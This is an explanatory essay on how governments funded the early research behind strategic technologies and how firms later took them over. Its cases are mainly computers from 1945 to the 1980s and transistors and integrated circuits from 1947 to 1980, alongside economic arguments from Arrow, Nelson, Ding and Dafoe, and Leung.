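# Strategic technologies: public research at the start, development by firms afterwards

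## What the pattern is and why it might be expected

Many of the technologies that modern states rely on for security and wealth have a similar history. Governments paid for much of the early research, often for military reasons and while private investors stayed away. Firms later took over most of the spending and turned the results into products people would buy. Computers, jet aircraft, the Internet and many medicines fit this description at least roughly, though some technologies stalled and a few large industries needed little public help.

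Ruttan (2001), in *The Role of the Public Sector in Technology Development*, concluded that government had played an important part in almost every American industry that became globally competitive. Ruttan's oldest case is the musket. Gunsmiths filed and fitted each part by hand, so armies had to take armourers into the field to repair guns. Interchangeable parts removed that need, but before 1840 only the US Army could afford to make them on a large scale, at armouries such as Springfield and Harpers Ferry. In the 1850s a visiting British committee had ten Springfield muskets, each made in a different year, taken apart and their parts mixed, then watched a workman reassemble the guns with only a screwdriver. Machinists from the gun factories brought the method to a Connecticut sewing-machine maker in 1857. Bicycle makers developed it further, and Henry Ford used it to build cars.

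Who pays for a technology and who does the work are separate matters. During the Second World War, the US government paid universities and companies to do research, and aircraft makers built missiles for the state long before private customers had a use for rockets. In such cases, firms were involved from the start, but the source of the money later changed.

### What makes a technology strategic

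The word "strategic" needs some care, since the label brings money and attention to whatever carries it. In ordinary use, a strategic technology is one whose effects on national security or wealth are so large that states do not leave it to the market alone. Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, turn that idea into a rough formula:

strategic level = importance × externality × nationalization

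Importance is economic or military usefulness. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction, so the buyer and seller have little reason to consider it. Nationalization here means the degree to which that cost or benefit stays with one country and does not reach its rivals. The three terms are multiplied, so if any one of them is near zero, the product is too. An infantry platoon needs its M240 machine gun, but most states can easily make or buy one, so the gun is not strategic. A brewing technique that takes years to master might keep competitors out, but beer matters too little to national power for the technique to be strategic.

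Ding and Dafoe describe three ways the relevant externalities arise. The cumulative logic applies when experience, scale or high initial costs protect early leaders. Their example is aircraft engines since 1945, where Chinese makers still trailed the best producers when the paper appeared, despite state support. The infrastructure logic applies to technologies whose benefits spread through a whole economy or military without returning to whoever paid for them. American railways between 1850 and 1890 let workers move, factories grow and food reach distant markets, and no railway company could charge for all of these benefits.

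The remaining logic, dependency, concerns goods that have few substitutes and that an enemy can cut off. Chile produced almost 80 percent of the world's nitrates, which Germany needed for explosives, and in the First World War the British blockade stopped the shipments. German chemists had already begun looking for a replacement because of fears of a nitrate shortage for fertiliser. By 1909, as Ruttan recounts, Fritz Haber had worked out how to make ammonia from hydrogen and nitrogen, and in 1913 the chemical firm BASF was making it on a commercial scale.

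This theory describes what leaders should treat as strategic, but they often choose differently. Ding and Dafoe list publications in basic science as important and having large spillovers, but give them a strategic level of roughly zero because rivals benefit about as much as the country that paid. National rivalry therefore explains public money for engines and chips better than it explains money for physics departments, so public funding of basic research needs a different argument.

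### Why firms hold back

That argument came from two economists with ties to the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked largely for the US Air Force. Richard Nelson's *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* (1959) made the case for basic research, and Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) extended the reasoning to invention in general. Nelson later restated the core of the argument in the abstract of *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Research"*, writing that basic research makes later inventions possible or easier, often a wide range of them, but that nobody can predict which ones.

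Arrow treats research as the production of information, which is hard to sell. If a firm runs elaborate tests and finds that a certain metal resists high heat, everyone who uses the metal for that property benefits, and so does a rival who is prompted to test related metals. No workable patent law could make them all pay. Selling the information privately is hardly easier, because a buyer cannot judge its worth without seeing it, and after seeing it has no need to pay. The problem is worst for basic research, because its results are used only in other research. A firm can profit from it only by keeping the results from others, which slows the whole field down.

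Uncertainty also discourages firms from investing in research. They can insure a warehouse against fire, but insurance against failed inventions would give inventors less reason to try hard. Arrow thought large companies could partly solve this by running many small projects at once, in effect insuring themselves. Fundamental research may also take a very long time to pay off. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) points out that firms have trouble forecasting when it will, and commercial pressure draws their money towards improving existing products.

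A small calculation shows how these obstacles combine. A project costs 100 today and returns 1,000 after 25 years. An investor discounts the later sum by the yearly return the same money could earn elsewhere. At 12 percent, the 1,000 is worth about 59 today (1,000 ÷ 1.12²⁵), so a firm that wants 12 percent declines. At 3 percent, it is worth about 478, so a government that can borrow cheaply may accept. The break-even rate is about 9.6 percent.

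If the firm captures only a fifth of the return, 200, and competitors and customers get the rest, its share is worth 12 today at the higher rate and 96 at the lower one. Even a firm that used the government's rate of 3 percent would refuse, although the project is worth 478 to society at that rate.

The choice of rates is open to dispute, but spillovers can deter firms even if governments also use 12 percent. Part of that rate is a charge for risk, and the risk does not vanish when taxpayers bear it. Arrow held that governments bear risk better than firms do. Someone who rejects that claim might say that 12 percent is the right rate for everyone and that nobody should fund the project. But a project that returned 5,000 after 25 years would be worth 294 at 12 percent, easily enough to justify its cost. A firm that captured a fifth of the return would value it at only 59 and would not fund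 it.

Competition can also produce too much research of certain kinds. The National Research Council describes firms that redesign a whole product to take a rival's customers with a minor feature, crowd into the same few drug markets, or spend heavily to file a patent a week before a rival. It judges that, on balance, firms still underinvest in research. The theory predicts that firms will do too little basic research, not that they will do none. Some do it to follow advances at the frontier or to understand what their rivals are doing.

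Nelson came to think the early papers were too simple. In *Reflections on “The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research”* (2006), he argues that researchers often cannot imagine the path a technology will take, let alone attach probabilities to it. If so, nobody could know the 1,000 in the example at the start, and a government official would be guessing as much as a company director. In practice, governments have seldom needed the economic argument. Harvey Brooks, in a chapter published by the National Academies, notes that American politicians used national security to win broader support for projects such as the Interstate Highway System in 1956.

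### What governments can do about it

The most direct tool is the research grant, which pays for work before anyone knows what it is good for. Development contracts come later and cost more. Under a cost-plus contract, the government covers a firm's expenses and adds a fee, usually fixed, so the government carries the risk. Arrow saw why the military needed such contracts and why they weaken firms' incentive to keep costs down.

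Procurement, the purchase of finished goods, leaves more of the risk with the firm. In a comment printed with Arrow's paper, C. J. Hitch of RAND described how the Air Force moved from procurement to development contracts. Before the Second World War, its predecessor, the Army Air Corps, announced roughly what aircraft it wanted, companies built prototypes with their own money, and the winner received a production order. By about 1960, companies competed with drawings, and the winner received a development contract. A new aircraft or missile then cost between $0.5 billion and $2 billion to develop, more than any company could risk. Hitch thought the new method rewarded optimistic promises and removed competition once the Air Force had chosen a company.

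Governments also run their own laboratories or support them at public universities. American agriculture is a long-standing example, with the first state experiment station founded in Connecticut in 1877. Private spending on agricultural research overtook public spending by the early 1970s, but the public laboratories stayed open. In 1996, private spending was about $3.9 billion and public spending about $3.1 billion, in Ruttan's figures.

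Patent and competition rules cost the treasury little and work by changing firms' incentives. A patent lets an inventor charge for an idea, but it also keeps some people from using it. Firms rely on patents heavily in pharmaceuticals and much less in computing, according to the National Research Council. Competition rules matter because, in Arrow's model, a secure monopolist has less to gain from an invention than a newcomer does. If the monopolist earns 60 from the old product and would earn 100 from a new one, it gains only 40 from the invention, while a newcomer would gain the full 100.

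### Vannevar Bush and the linear model

The best-known plan for using these tools came from Vannevar Bush, the engineer who directed America's wartime Office of Scientific Research and Development. By mid-1946 that office had spent more than $536 million through some 2,500 contracts with universities and companies. Bush's 1945 report to the president, *Science, The Endless Frontier*, proposed continuing this method in peacetime. *A New Endless Frontier* (2026), from the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a US policy group, reports that Bush wanted a National Research Foundation with a budget rising from $33.5 million to $122.5 million over five years. The foundation would give universities steady money and leave them in control of the research.

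Bush called basic research "the pacemaker of technological progress". Readers have usually taken this to imply a linear model, in which basic research leads to applied research, then development, and finally production. SCSP describes the division of labour as "government funds, universities discover and industry applies", but adds that this premise no longer holds because industry now has the frontier tools. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, told the Senate much the same in its *Testimony regarding science standards and strategic competition*, and urged Congress to abandon the model in which investigators direct their own basic research.

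A more basic weakness of the linear model as history is that technology often comes before the science. The armouries made interchangeable parts without any new theory of metals. At Bell Laboratories, William Shockley's team built a semiconductor amplifier that worked, but not in the way they had predicted. According to Nelson, Shockley went back to the physics to understand why, and this work eventually led to a Nobel Prize. Doctors prescribe some effective drugs without knowing exactly why they work. Much of what universities call basic research also starts from practical problems, as in cancer research or materials science. Industrial research managers name such fields as the most useful to them.

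*Academic research and industrial innovation* (Mansfield, 1991) estimates how often new products depend directly on recent academic research. Across seven American industries between 1975 and 1985, an average of 11 percent of new products could not have appeared without substantial delay if that research had not been done. The share was 27 percent for drugs and 1 percent for oil. These figures leave out older science and other channels that Brooks describes in *The relationship between science and technology*, such as laboratory instruments and methods that are later used in factories.

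The case for public research still holds despite the objection, but the objection changes what governments would have to fund. If engineers learn a good deal by building things, university grants will address only part of the problem, and development contracts and early purchases may matter as much.

### A life cycle in three phases

Leung (2019), in *Who will govern artificial intelligence?*, offers the fullest model of how the handover from public research to firms proceeds. It covers what Leung calls strategic general purpose technologies, which have wide uses, great economic value and serious effects on security. In the model, the state wants economic growth, military strength and protection from the technology's dangers, firms want profit, and researchers want to pursue research. These goals stay the same throughout the cycle, but money and technical ability move towards firms, which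 changes what each party seeks from the others.

| Phase | The state | Firms | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergence and promise | Funds early work for its possible economic and military value | Mostly wait, because the commercial prospects are too uncertain | Want public money and the freedom to follow their questions |
| Commercialisation and proliferation | Wants firms' products for military use and begins to worry about misuse | Want new markets, at home and abroad | Turn to private funding and build ties across borders |
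| Consolidation and contestation | Wants to regulate the technology and limit its spread to adversaries | A few dominant firms defend their markets and resist limits on sales | Want open exchange, and clash with firms over ethics and with the state over secrecy |

The last phase typically begins when an accident or a notorious case of misuse gives the state public support for new rules. Leung applies the scheme to American aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography, then uses it to make predictions about artificial intelligence. The timing varies a great deal. Emergence lasts from 1957 to 1991 in aerospace but only from 1970 to 1980 in cryptography.

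Aerospace also fits the opening phase poorly, since firms did not wait for a commercial market. Of the sixteen companies that dominated the American missile industry in 1959, eight were established aircraft makers, including the six largest. They could do without a commercial market because they had the government as a customer.

The three histories support the model less strongly than they appear to. Leung built the model from earlier literature and "general intuition", and acknowledges refining it in response to the cases, so they are not independent tests of it. Leung also considered only technologies that had already developed from basic research into a mature industry, which excluded any that failed partway and might have contradicted the model. All three cases are American. Nuclear technology was left out because it scored low on general usefulness, and microprocessors because they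 scored low on security relevance. The low score for microprocessors is hard to reconcile with Ding and Dafoe's view that integrated circuits have been strategic since 1980. Because reactors and chips did not help shape the model, they are a fairer test of it than the three chosen cases.

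## Electronic computers and software, 1945 to the 1980s

Computing fits the opening phase of the model better than aerospace does, although it is not one of Leung's three cases. The American military paid for most of the early machines, at a time when the companies best able to build them doubted that anyone else would want one.

Firms had begun work on electronic calculation before the war. By 1940 two engineers at National Cash Register (NCR) had a prototype electronic calculator, and IBM, which dominated the American market for punched-card accounting machines, ran a small research effort. At the end of 1942 the US Navy took over the NCR laboratory to build codebreaking machines, and the Army lost the people who had been working on a calculator for its artillery. Flamm (1988), in *Military Roots*, infers from the dates that this loss made the Army reconsider a proposal it had ignored a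 few months earlier.

John Mauchly at the University of Pennsylvania proposed ENIAC and worked on it with the engineer J. Presper Eckert. The machine calculated with almost 18,000 vacuum tubes, which switch electric current much faster than mechanical relays. Vannevar Bush's wartime research office fiercely opposed the project, and one of Bush's colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) thought electronic parts were too unreliable for computing. The Army could ignore this advice because it had its own money. If Bush's office had controlled all public research funds, ENIAC would probably never have got past the proposal.

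### Open designs and secret ones

The Army wanted ENIAC to compute artillery firing tables, but the war ended before the machine was ready, and its first job was a calculation for the hydrogen bomb. Operators had to rewire it for every new problem. The team's next design, EDVAC, would keep its instructions in memory, so operators could change the program without rewiring it. The mathematician John von Neumann described this design in a draft report in 1945, and copies soon circulated widely among scientists.

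Eckert and Mauchly left the university in 1946 to build computers for sale, and a dispute followed over who owned the EDVAC ideas. The Army's patent lawyers settled it by ruling that the ideas were in the public domain because too much time had passed since the EDVAC report came out. As a result, nobody could charge for the basic design that nearly all later computers follow.

Von Neumann's own computer, at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, spread in much the same way. Under its funding contracts, working drawings went to five other research centres, which built copies. IBM modelled the logical structure of its first true electronic computer, the 701, on the Princeton machine. In *Federal Policy and the Development of Semiconductors, Computer Hardware, and Computer Software*, Mowery (2011) thinks the American military shared its designs because it expected to need a whole industry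 and research community behind the technology. The British and Soviet militaries did not take this view. Rivals could also read the plans, which was a drawback in Ding and Dafoe's terms, and engineers in Moscow built one of several unofficial copies of the Princeton machine.

Britain had an electronic machine, Colossus, two years before ENIAC. Codebreakers at Bletchley Park began using it in 1943 to read German Army messages, and had ten of the improved version by the end of the war. Colossus was smaller than ENIAC and built for one purpose, but its circuits did comparable work. The British government kept the details secret until the mid-1970s, so companies could not openly copy the machine or advertise what they had learned from it.

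The US Navy's codebreaking machines were as secret as Britain's Colossus, and the Navy's engineers knew how Colossus worked because the two countries exchanged technical information. People who had worked for the Navy took that knowledge into industry. Ralph Palmer, an IBM engineer who had spent part of the war at the Navy's laboratory, returned to IBM and led its move into electronics. Other Navy codebreakers founded Engineering Research Associates (ERA), which built a computer for the Navy and received permission a year later to sell a commercial version.

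### Nineteen public projects and few private investors

Flamm counted at least nineteen government-funded projects that produced computers between 1945 and 1955. The six below, from the list that Mowery reprints, varied widely in cost and sponsor.

| Machine | First ran | Main sponsors | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENIAC | 1945 | Army | $750,000 |
| SEAC | 1950 | Air Force | $188,000 |
| UNIVAC | 1951 | Army, through the Census Bureau; Air Force | $400,000–500,000 |
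| Institute for Advanced Study | 1951 | Army, Navy, Atomic Energy Commission, the firm RCA | $650,000 |
| Whirlwind | 1951 | Navy, Air Force | $4–5 million |
| IBM's NORC | 1955 | Navy | $2.5 million |

Private money was hard to find. The founders of ERA approached seventeen companies and various individuals before they found a backer, who had connections in the Navy. NCR turned down the Navy's request to go on building codebreaking machines and returned to office equipment. Eckert and Mauchly took a fixed fee of $100,000 from an aircraft company for a small computer that cost them $278,000 to develop, and in 1950 they had to sell their firm to Remington Rand, a maker of typewriters. Their UNIVAC later sold well, with forty-six built in all, but they could not afford to stay independent until then.

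One civilian agency, the National Bureau of Standards, tried to fill the gap. It built SEAC, the first stored-program computer in regular use in the United States, steered government contracts towards small firms such as Eckert and Mauchly's, and wanted to help American companies exploit wartime inventions. It lost this role in a dispute over a car-battery additive. The bureau had found the additive worthless, and the manufacturer campaigned against the bureau in Congress. In 1953 the new secretary of commerce complained that the bureau's officials "discount entirely the play of the marketplace". The bureau's budget fell by about half and its computer programme never recovered, even though the National Academy of Sciences confirmed the battery tests. Business made no comparable attack on the military programmes, which supports Brooks's point that national security wins support that other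 purposes do not.

### Whirlwind and SAGE

Even military projects could lose support. Whirlwind began at MIT in 1944 as a flight simulator for the Navy, with a planned cost of $875,000. Its leader, Jay Forrester, decided that only a digital computer could respond to a pilot quickly enough, and the budget grew. By fiscal 1949, MIT's request equaled about 80 percent of the Office of Naval Research's mathematics budget. In 1950, a review panel concluded that the computer, by then separate from the simulator, had no suitable mission.

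After the Soviet atomic test of 1949, the Air Force wanted to track enemy bombers across the whole continent, and it took over most of the funding of the Whirlwind computer. The Navy spent about $3.6 million on Whirlwind in total and the Air Force $13.8 million, according to the National Research Council's *The Organization of Federal Support* (1999).

The air-defence system that grew out of it, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment (SAGE), had requirements that no office computer of the time had to meet. Each centre received data from more than 100 sources, mostly radars, and had to show operators where aircraft were at that moment. The computers therefore had to exchange data over telephone lines and display aircraft on screens, where an operator could select one with a light pen. They also had to keep working when parts failed, so each of the 23 centres had two machines, one running and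 one on standby.

All of this depended on fast memory. Many early computers stored data as pulses of sound in mercury and had to wait for the right pulse to come round. Forrester first tried special electronic tubes, which were expensive and unreliable, then small magnetic rings. Each ring held a single 1 or 0, depending on the direction of its magnetism, and the computer could go straight to any ring. By 1953 Whirlwind ran entirely on this "core" memory and could read an item in nine millionths of a second. Researchers at Harvard and RCA had similar ideas at about the same time, so the rings would probably have appeared without Whirlwind, but the MIT version was technically better and SAGE paid to develop it. Core memory remained the standard until the early 1970s.

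IBM built 56 computers for SAGE and earned more than $500 million from them. At the project's peak, between 7,000 and 8,000 IBM employees worked on it. The company worked with MIT on producing core memory and learned how to run a large real-time network. It used that experience to develop the SABRE reservation system with American Airlines.

SAGE also created a supply of programmers. The RAND Corporation took on the software, and its software division grew larger than the rest of RAND before becoming a separate non-profit company, the System Development Corporation. The company had to follow Air Force pay scales, so it could not match outside offers, and it chose not to discourage people from leaving. By 1963 it had trained more than 10,000 employees, of whom 6,000 had moved to other businesses. This was the kind of spillover Arrow had in mind, since an ordinary firm has little reason to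 train people for its competitors.

SAGE was poor value as a defence system. It cost an estimated $8 billion to $12 billion, and when the last centre opened in 1963 the main threat came from missiles, which it could not stop. The benefits to industry, such as those for airline reservations and the training of programmers, were by-products. A programme designed to produce them might have cost far less, but Congress would probably not have voted sums like SAGE's for civilian purposes.

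### How IBM reached ordinary customers

Between 1949 and 1959, the federal government paid for 59 percent of the computer research and development at seven leading firms, including IBM, General Electric and RCA. At IBM the share was still about 35 percent in 1963. These figures don't show how much the firms would have spent without federal money.

Expected sales to the government also mattered. IBM developed the 701 with its own money after a survey during the Korean War persuaded its president that federal demand would support twenty machines. It had built nineteen by 1954 and rented them for $20,000 a month. IBM then developed the 650, a smaller computer for business. It forecast sales of 250 and sold 1,800. The forecast included 50 sales to the federal government, and Mowery reports that these expected sales influenced the decision to put the machine into full-scale development.

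Accounts of the sales forecast differ. IBM's own history and the Computer History Museum's *IBM 650 System* both give about 50 as the expected total. That figure may cover only the federal part, since *Military Roots* mentions a pledge by IBM's Washington office to sell fifty machines to government users. The pledge came from IBM's own salespeople and did not bind the government to buy anything. But it made a doubtful investment look safer when IBM was deciding, even though federal buyers were a small part of the eventual market.

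Many of IBM's rivals also had government money, so that money does not explain why IBM did better. ERA accounted for an estimated 80 percent of the value of computers sold in the United States through 1952. It built what its military customers specified, delivered the hardware and got little feedback from users. Its first commercial model came without manuals or an operating system, and paper tape was almost the only input it accepted.

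IBM already had salespeople who knew how offices worked and factories that made precise mechanical equipment. Its plant at Endicott, New York, had long produced card machines, and the same skills went into printers and disk drives, whose moving parts were as important as their electronics. According to Columbia University's history of computing, the 650 worked with the card equipment that many customers already rented, so a company could adopt it without replacing that equipment. IBM also gave about 100 computers to universities in the 1950s on condition that they taught computing courses.

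### Antitrust and the software industry

By the mid-1950s IBM's strength had become a concern for the Justice Department, which had sued it in 1952. IBM settled in January 1956 without admitting any wrongdoing. The judgment of the U.S. District Court, S.D. New York, in *United States v. International Business Machines Corporation* (1956), changed the terms on which others could use IBM's machines and inventions:

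- IBM had to offer its machines for sale as well as for rent, at prices in reasonable proportion to the rental charges.
- It had to license its existing patents, and any it acquired in the next five years, to anyone who applied. It could charge a reasonable royalty, except on existing patents for punched cards and the machines that made them.
- It had to sell spare parts to independent repairers and, for five years, offer to train them.
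- It had to move its business of processing data for customers into a separate company, which could not use the IBM name.

Wiener, writing in the trade press, credits the decree with creating independent businesses that leased and resold IBM equipment. Its effect on computer makers was probably smaller. A decree of the same year also opened up AT&T's patents, but IBM held less of the important technology in computers than AT&T did in transistors. The government estimated that IBM still took about 70 percent of general-purpose computer revenue in the late 1960s.

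IBM included programs and programmers' services in the price of its computers, so independent software firms had to compete with something that looked free. As a second antitrust suit approached, IBM's general counsel warned that the company would lose if it had to defend this practice. Its chief executive, Thomas Watson Jr., decided late in 1968 to charge for them separately, and in June 1969 IBM offered seventeen programs for lease on their own. The Justice Department sued anyway, and dropped the case in 1982 without a verdict.

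*Tech Dominance and the Policeman at the Elbow* (2020) argues that the antitrust suit against IBM helped create the software industry even though it failed. There is good evidence that the suit influenced IBM's 1969 decision to sell software separately from its computers, because Watson's autobiography and other IBM insiders connect the decision to the legal threat. But a few companies already sold software, and IBM's System/360, a family of computers that could all run the same programs, had given them a much larger market, so the suit probably brought the change forward. The chapter makes a similar case about the IBM personal computer, for which IBM let Microsoft keep the right to sell the operating system to other manufacturers. Fear of antitrust trouble may have contributed, but IBM was also in a hurry and had had bad experiences writing operating systems.

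### COBOL, Ada and the loss of federal influence

In 1959 the Defense Department brought together experts from government, universities and companies to define COBOL, a common language for business programs. Two manufacturers had working versions by 1960. The department then required every general-purpose computer it bought to support COBOL and had its own business programs written in the language. It bought so much custom software that manufacturers and programmers had good reason to comply, and COBOL spread through private business as well.

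In the 1980s the Defense Department tried again with Ada, which it intended for all military software. It hoped commercial developers would use the language too, so that civilian and military programs could share code, but few developers did. Flamm (2001), in *The Federal Partnership with U.S. Industry in U.S. Computer Research*, predicted that Ada would become "the Latin of computer languages", used only by its supporters inside the Pentagon.

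The comparison is imperfect because COBOL appeared when there were few programs to replace, while Ada had to compete with a huge stock of existing code. The department's spending on software rose more than thirtyfold in real terms between 1964 and 1990, but commercial demand eventually grew faster, and developers followed the larger market.

The federal share of computer manufacturers' research and development funding also fell, from about 60 percent in the 1950s to roughly a third by the mid-1960s, 13 percent by 1980 and 0.4 percent by 1997. The government kept its influence longest over the most powerful machines, which its weapons laboratories and codebreakers needed. By 1966 it had no more than a tenth of all the computers installed in the country, but in 1972 it still bought more than 40 percent of computers in the highest performance class.

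### Computer science becomes a university subject

The United States and Canada had six university computer science departments that awarded doctorates in 1965, 56 in 1975 and 148 in 1995, according to the National Research Council's *Lessons from History* (1999). The number of new doctorates per year rose from 19 in 1966 to more than 900 in 1995. The early figures are somewhat too low, because some universities taught the subject in electrical engineering departments.

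The federal government paid for much of this growth. It supplied about half of the $97 million that universities spent on computer equipment in 1963, and computer makers contributed 16 percent. By 1965 the computing office of the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency had a budget of $15 million. The agency also funded the ARPANET and much of the early work on artificial intelligence. Hiring by the commercial industry gave students a reason to enrol, but companies paid for little of the research that trained them. From 1973 to the late 1990s federal agencies supplied roughly 70 percent of the money for computer science research at universities, while their share of funding for manufacturers' research fell almost to zero.

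## Transistors and integrated circuits, 1947 to 1980

Researchers at AT&T's Bell Laboratories invented the transistor in late 1947, and an engineer at Texas Instruments built the first integrated circuit in 1958. Their employers paid for most of this work. The government mattered more afterwards, when it helped firms learn to manufacture the devices and bought a large share of what they made. The two inventions behind modern electronics therefore fit poorly with the idea that public research comes first and firms take over later.

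### Two inventions and who paid for them

A transistor amplifies or switches an electric current, as a vacuum tube does, but is smaller and more rugged. It is made of a semiconductor, a material such as germanium or silicon that conducts electricity under some conditions and not others. Bell's research director, Mervin Kelly, started a programme of basic research on these materials in the 1930s because the growing telephone network would need huge numbers of switches and amplifiers. Slomovic (1988) reports in *Anteing Up*, a RAND paper, that there is no evidence that military demand did much to prompt the invention. AT&T could use its own discoveries on a large enough scale to justify the cost of the research, so it avoided much of the problem that Arrow described.

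Bell's team built on semiconductor research that the government had funded during the war for radar. One of the wartime groups, at Purdue University, continued after 1945 with Army support and was trying to make its own semiconductor amplifier. Mowery recounts that when Bell showed the transistor to senior military researchers in June 1948, Shockley asked an Army official whether the Purdue group had already found the same effect and the military had made it secret. The official said it had not, but that Purdue was probably only six months away. If that guess was right, a publicly funded laboratory would have produced a transistor soon afterwards without Bell. However, the Army was paying for the Purdue work, so the official may have overestimated the group's progress.

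The integrated circuit addressed a reliability problem that the transistor had only eased. Military equipment contained more and more parts, and each part and each connection between parts could fail. Air Force Systems Command's *Integrated Circuits Come of Age* (1966) reports that the B-58 bomber had twelve times as many active electronic components, such as tubes, as the B-17 of the Second World War. In 1952 G. W. A. Dummer, of Britain's Royal Radar Establishment, suggested making an entire circuit in one solid block with no connecting wires.

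The American armed services backed other solutions. The Army spent $26 million between 1957 and 1963, mainly at RCA, on compact modules assembled from separate parts. The Navy worked on circuits made of thin films. The Air Force favoured what it called molecular electronics, in which a block of material would do the job of a whole circuit without containing counterparts to the circuit's individual parts.

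Engineers already made transistors from semiconductors, and Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments saw that they could make the circuit's other parts, such as resistors, from the same material. In September 1958 he demonstrated a handmade laboratory circuit on a single bar of germanium. Robert Noyce of Fairchild Semiconductor then realised that the planar process, which Fairchild had developed to mass-produce transistors on flat slices of silicon, could also make integrated circuits.

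The Air Force nevertheless claimed much of the credit. In the foreword to its report, General Bernard Schriever attributed the "birth and explosive growth" of integrated circuits to Defense Department policy, Air Force management and industry's response. His claim is stronger for the growth than for the birth. The report treats the integrated circuit as the first practical result of molecular electronics, but Kilby's circuit had the recognisable parts that molecular electronics was supposed to eliminate. The Air Force gave Texas Instruments a $1.15 million contract to develop the circuits only after Kilby had shown that one worked. Slomovic also quotes a 1977 MIT study, which found that practically none of the major semiconductor innovations came directly from defence-sponsored projects.

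Military demand still influenced what companies chose to invent. Texas Instruments knew that all three armed services wanted smaller and more reliable circuits, and Mowery compares the prospect of large orders to a prize. The company spent its own money and risked failure, but it had good reason to expect that the military would buy the circuits if it succeeded.

### Learning to make transistors

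The first transistors were hard to manufacture, unreliable, and worked only within a narrow temperature range. By 1953 the Defense Department was paying for pilot production lines at AT&T, General Electric, Raytheon, RCA and Sylvania, where engineers worked out how to make transistors in quantity. It also helped build full-scale factories, including a large one in Pennsylvania for AT&T's manufacturing arm. In 1956 the Army committed $14 million to improving transistor production at twelve firms. It paid for the engineering, and the firms paid for the equipment and factory space.

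The federal government funded nearly a quarter of the semiconductor industry's research and development in the late 1950s, compared with 59 percent at leading computer firms over the decade. It was more important as a customer. A 1952 study had found that 60 percent of the Navy's electronic equipment was not working satisfactorily because of vacuum tube problems, so the services had a strong reason to buy replacements.

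The military was willing to pay more for better transistors. Germanium transistors could not withstand the temperatures that military equipment had to. Texas Instruments introduced a silicon transistor in 1954, the military adopted it for radar and missiles, and for three years no other company made one. In the middle and late 1950s, the average device sold to the military cost about twice as much as one sold to a private customer. The government's share of all American semiconductor sales rose from 38 percent in 1955 to 48 percent in 1960.

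### Missiles, the Moon and the commercial market

Private customers were sceptical of integrated circuits at first. IBM, the largest private customer of every major semiconductor company in 1960, decided not to use them in its System/360 computers. Two government programmes took the risk instead. In 1962 NASA announced that it would use integrated circuits in the prototype guidance computer for Apollo, its programme to land people on the Moon. Shortly afterwards the Air Force chose them for the guidance system of Minuteman II, a long-range nuclear missile. Minuteman created a market for Texas Instruments and Apollo made NASA Fairchild's main customer, according to the Bush Center's *The Do's and Don'ts of industrial policy*.

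The table shows what happened next. The shares and total sales come from Mowery, and multiplying them gives the last column.

| Year | Government | Computers | Industrial | Consumer | Total US sales | Government purchases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | $4 million | $4 million |
| 1965 | 55% | 35% | 9% | 1% | $79 million | $43 million |
| 1969 | 36% | 44% | 16% | 4% | $413 million | $149 million |
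| 1974 | 20% | 36% | 30% | 15% | $1,204 million | $241 million |
| 1978 | 10% | 37.5% | 37.5% | 15% | $2,080 million | $208 million |

Government purchases of integrated circuits grew for most of the period, from $4 million in 1962 to about $149 million in 1969, and were higher still in 1974. The government's share of the market fell because other customers' purchases grew much faster, from nothing in 1962 to $264 million in 1969 and almost $1.9 billion in 1978. Firms took over the direction of the industry because commercial demand outgrew government demand.

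The table and the economist John Tilton's estimates differ mainly on how quickly commercial buyers arrived in the mid-1960s. Tilton put the government's share in 1965 at 72 percent, well above the table's 55 percent, but his figure for 1968, 37 percent, is close to the table's figure for 1969.

### Why early orders lowered costs

A semiconductor factory makes many identical circuits on each slice of silicon, and some of them don't work. As the factory processes more slices, its engineers find the causes of the faults and a larger proportion of the circuits work, so the cost of each working circuit falls. Economists call the relation between cumulative production and unit cost a learning curve. Tilton estimated that every doubling of cumulative output reduced the production cost of early semiconductor devices by 20 to 30 percent.

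Suppose the reduction is 25 percent. Each doubling then leaves 75 percent of the previous cost, and ten doublings leave

0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.056

or about 6 percent of the starting cost. A circuit that cost $50 at the beginning would cost about $2.80. The result depends heavily on the rate, since ten doublings would leave about 11 percent of the original cost at a 20 percent reduction and 3 percent at a 30 percent reduction.

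Ten doublings multiply cumulative output by 1,024, but most of that production comes in the last few. A firm that has made 1,000 circuits needs to make only 1,000 more for the first doubling, while the tenth takes another 512,000. An early customer can therefore bring costs down a long way with a fairly small order. By Tilton's figures, the federal government bought about $111 million worth of integrated circuits from 1962 to 1965, or 79 percent of all sales. The same amount would have bought less than a tenth of the industry's output in 1974.

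This calculation probably overstates the effect of the government orders. Costs fell as cumulative output rose, partly because of practice on the production line, but companies were also doing research to improve their designs and machinery, and lower prices led customers to buy more. Still, companies needed someone to buy their first, expensive circuits, and commercial customers had little reason to do so. The government also paid firms while the work was under way, which reduced their need for cash, and its engineers gave them detailed reports on how the circuits performed.

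### Patents, licences and second sources

Competition law and the military's purchasing rules helped prevent large orders from leaving one or two suppliers in control of the industry.

The Justice Department filed an antitrust suit against AT&T in 1949, less than two years after the invention of the transistor. AT&T was reluctant to enter a new business while the suit threatened its existence, and it may have avoided high licence fees for the same reason. The armed services, which had begun to support Bell's transistor research, also wanted the technology to spread. In September 1951 Bell held a symposium for 139 people from industry, 121 from the military and 41 university scientists, and the military distributed 3,000 copies of the proceedings at public expense. A second symposium, in 1952, taught those who had paid a $25,000 licence fee how to make transistors. Much of its advice concerned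 a type of transistor that a better design soon replaced.

AT&T settled the suit in January 1956 through a consent decree, an agreement that a court can enforce. The company had to stay within telecommunications and license its existing patents to anyone who asked. Mowery describes the licence fees as nominal, while *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) says there were none. AT&T asked for licences to other companies' patents in return, so it kept access to most of what its competitors invented.

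Watzinger and colleagues estimate that the compulsory licences increased later innovation based on Bell patents by 17 percent, mostly at young and small companies. In the journal version of the study, they compare Bell's patents with closely matched patents held by others. The estimate covers Bell patents in general, including many unrelated to transistors. The decree also cannot explain the start of the industry, since Texas Instruments was selling silicon transistors two years before it. The suit may have had more influence in those years than the eventual settlement.

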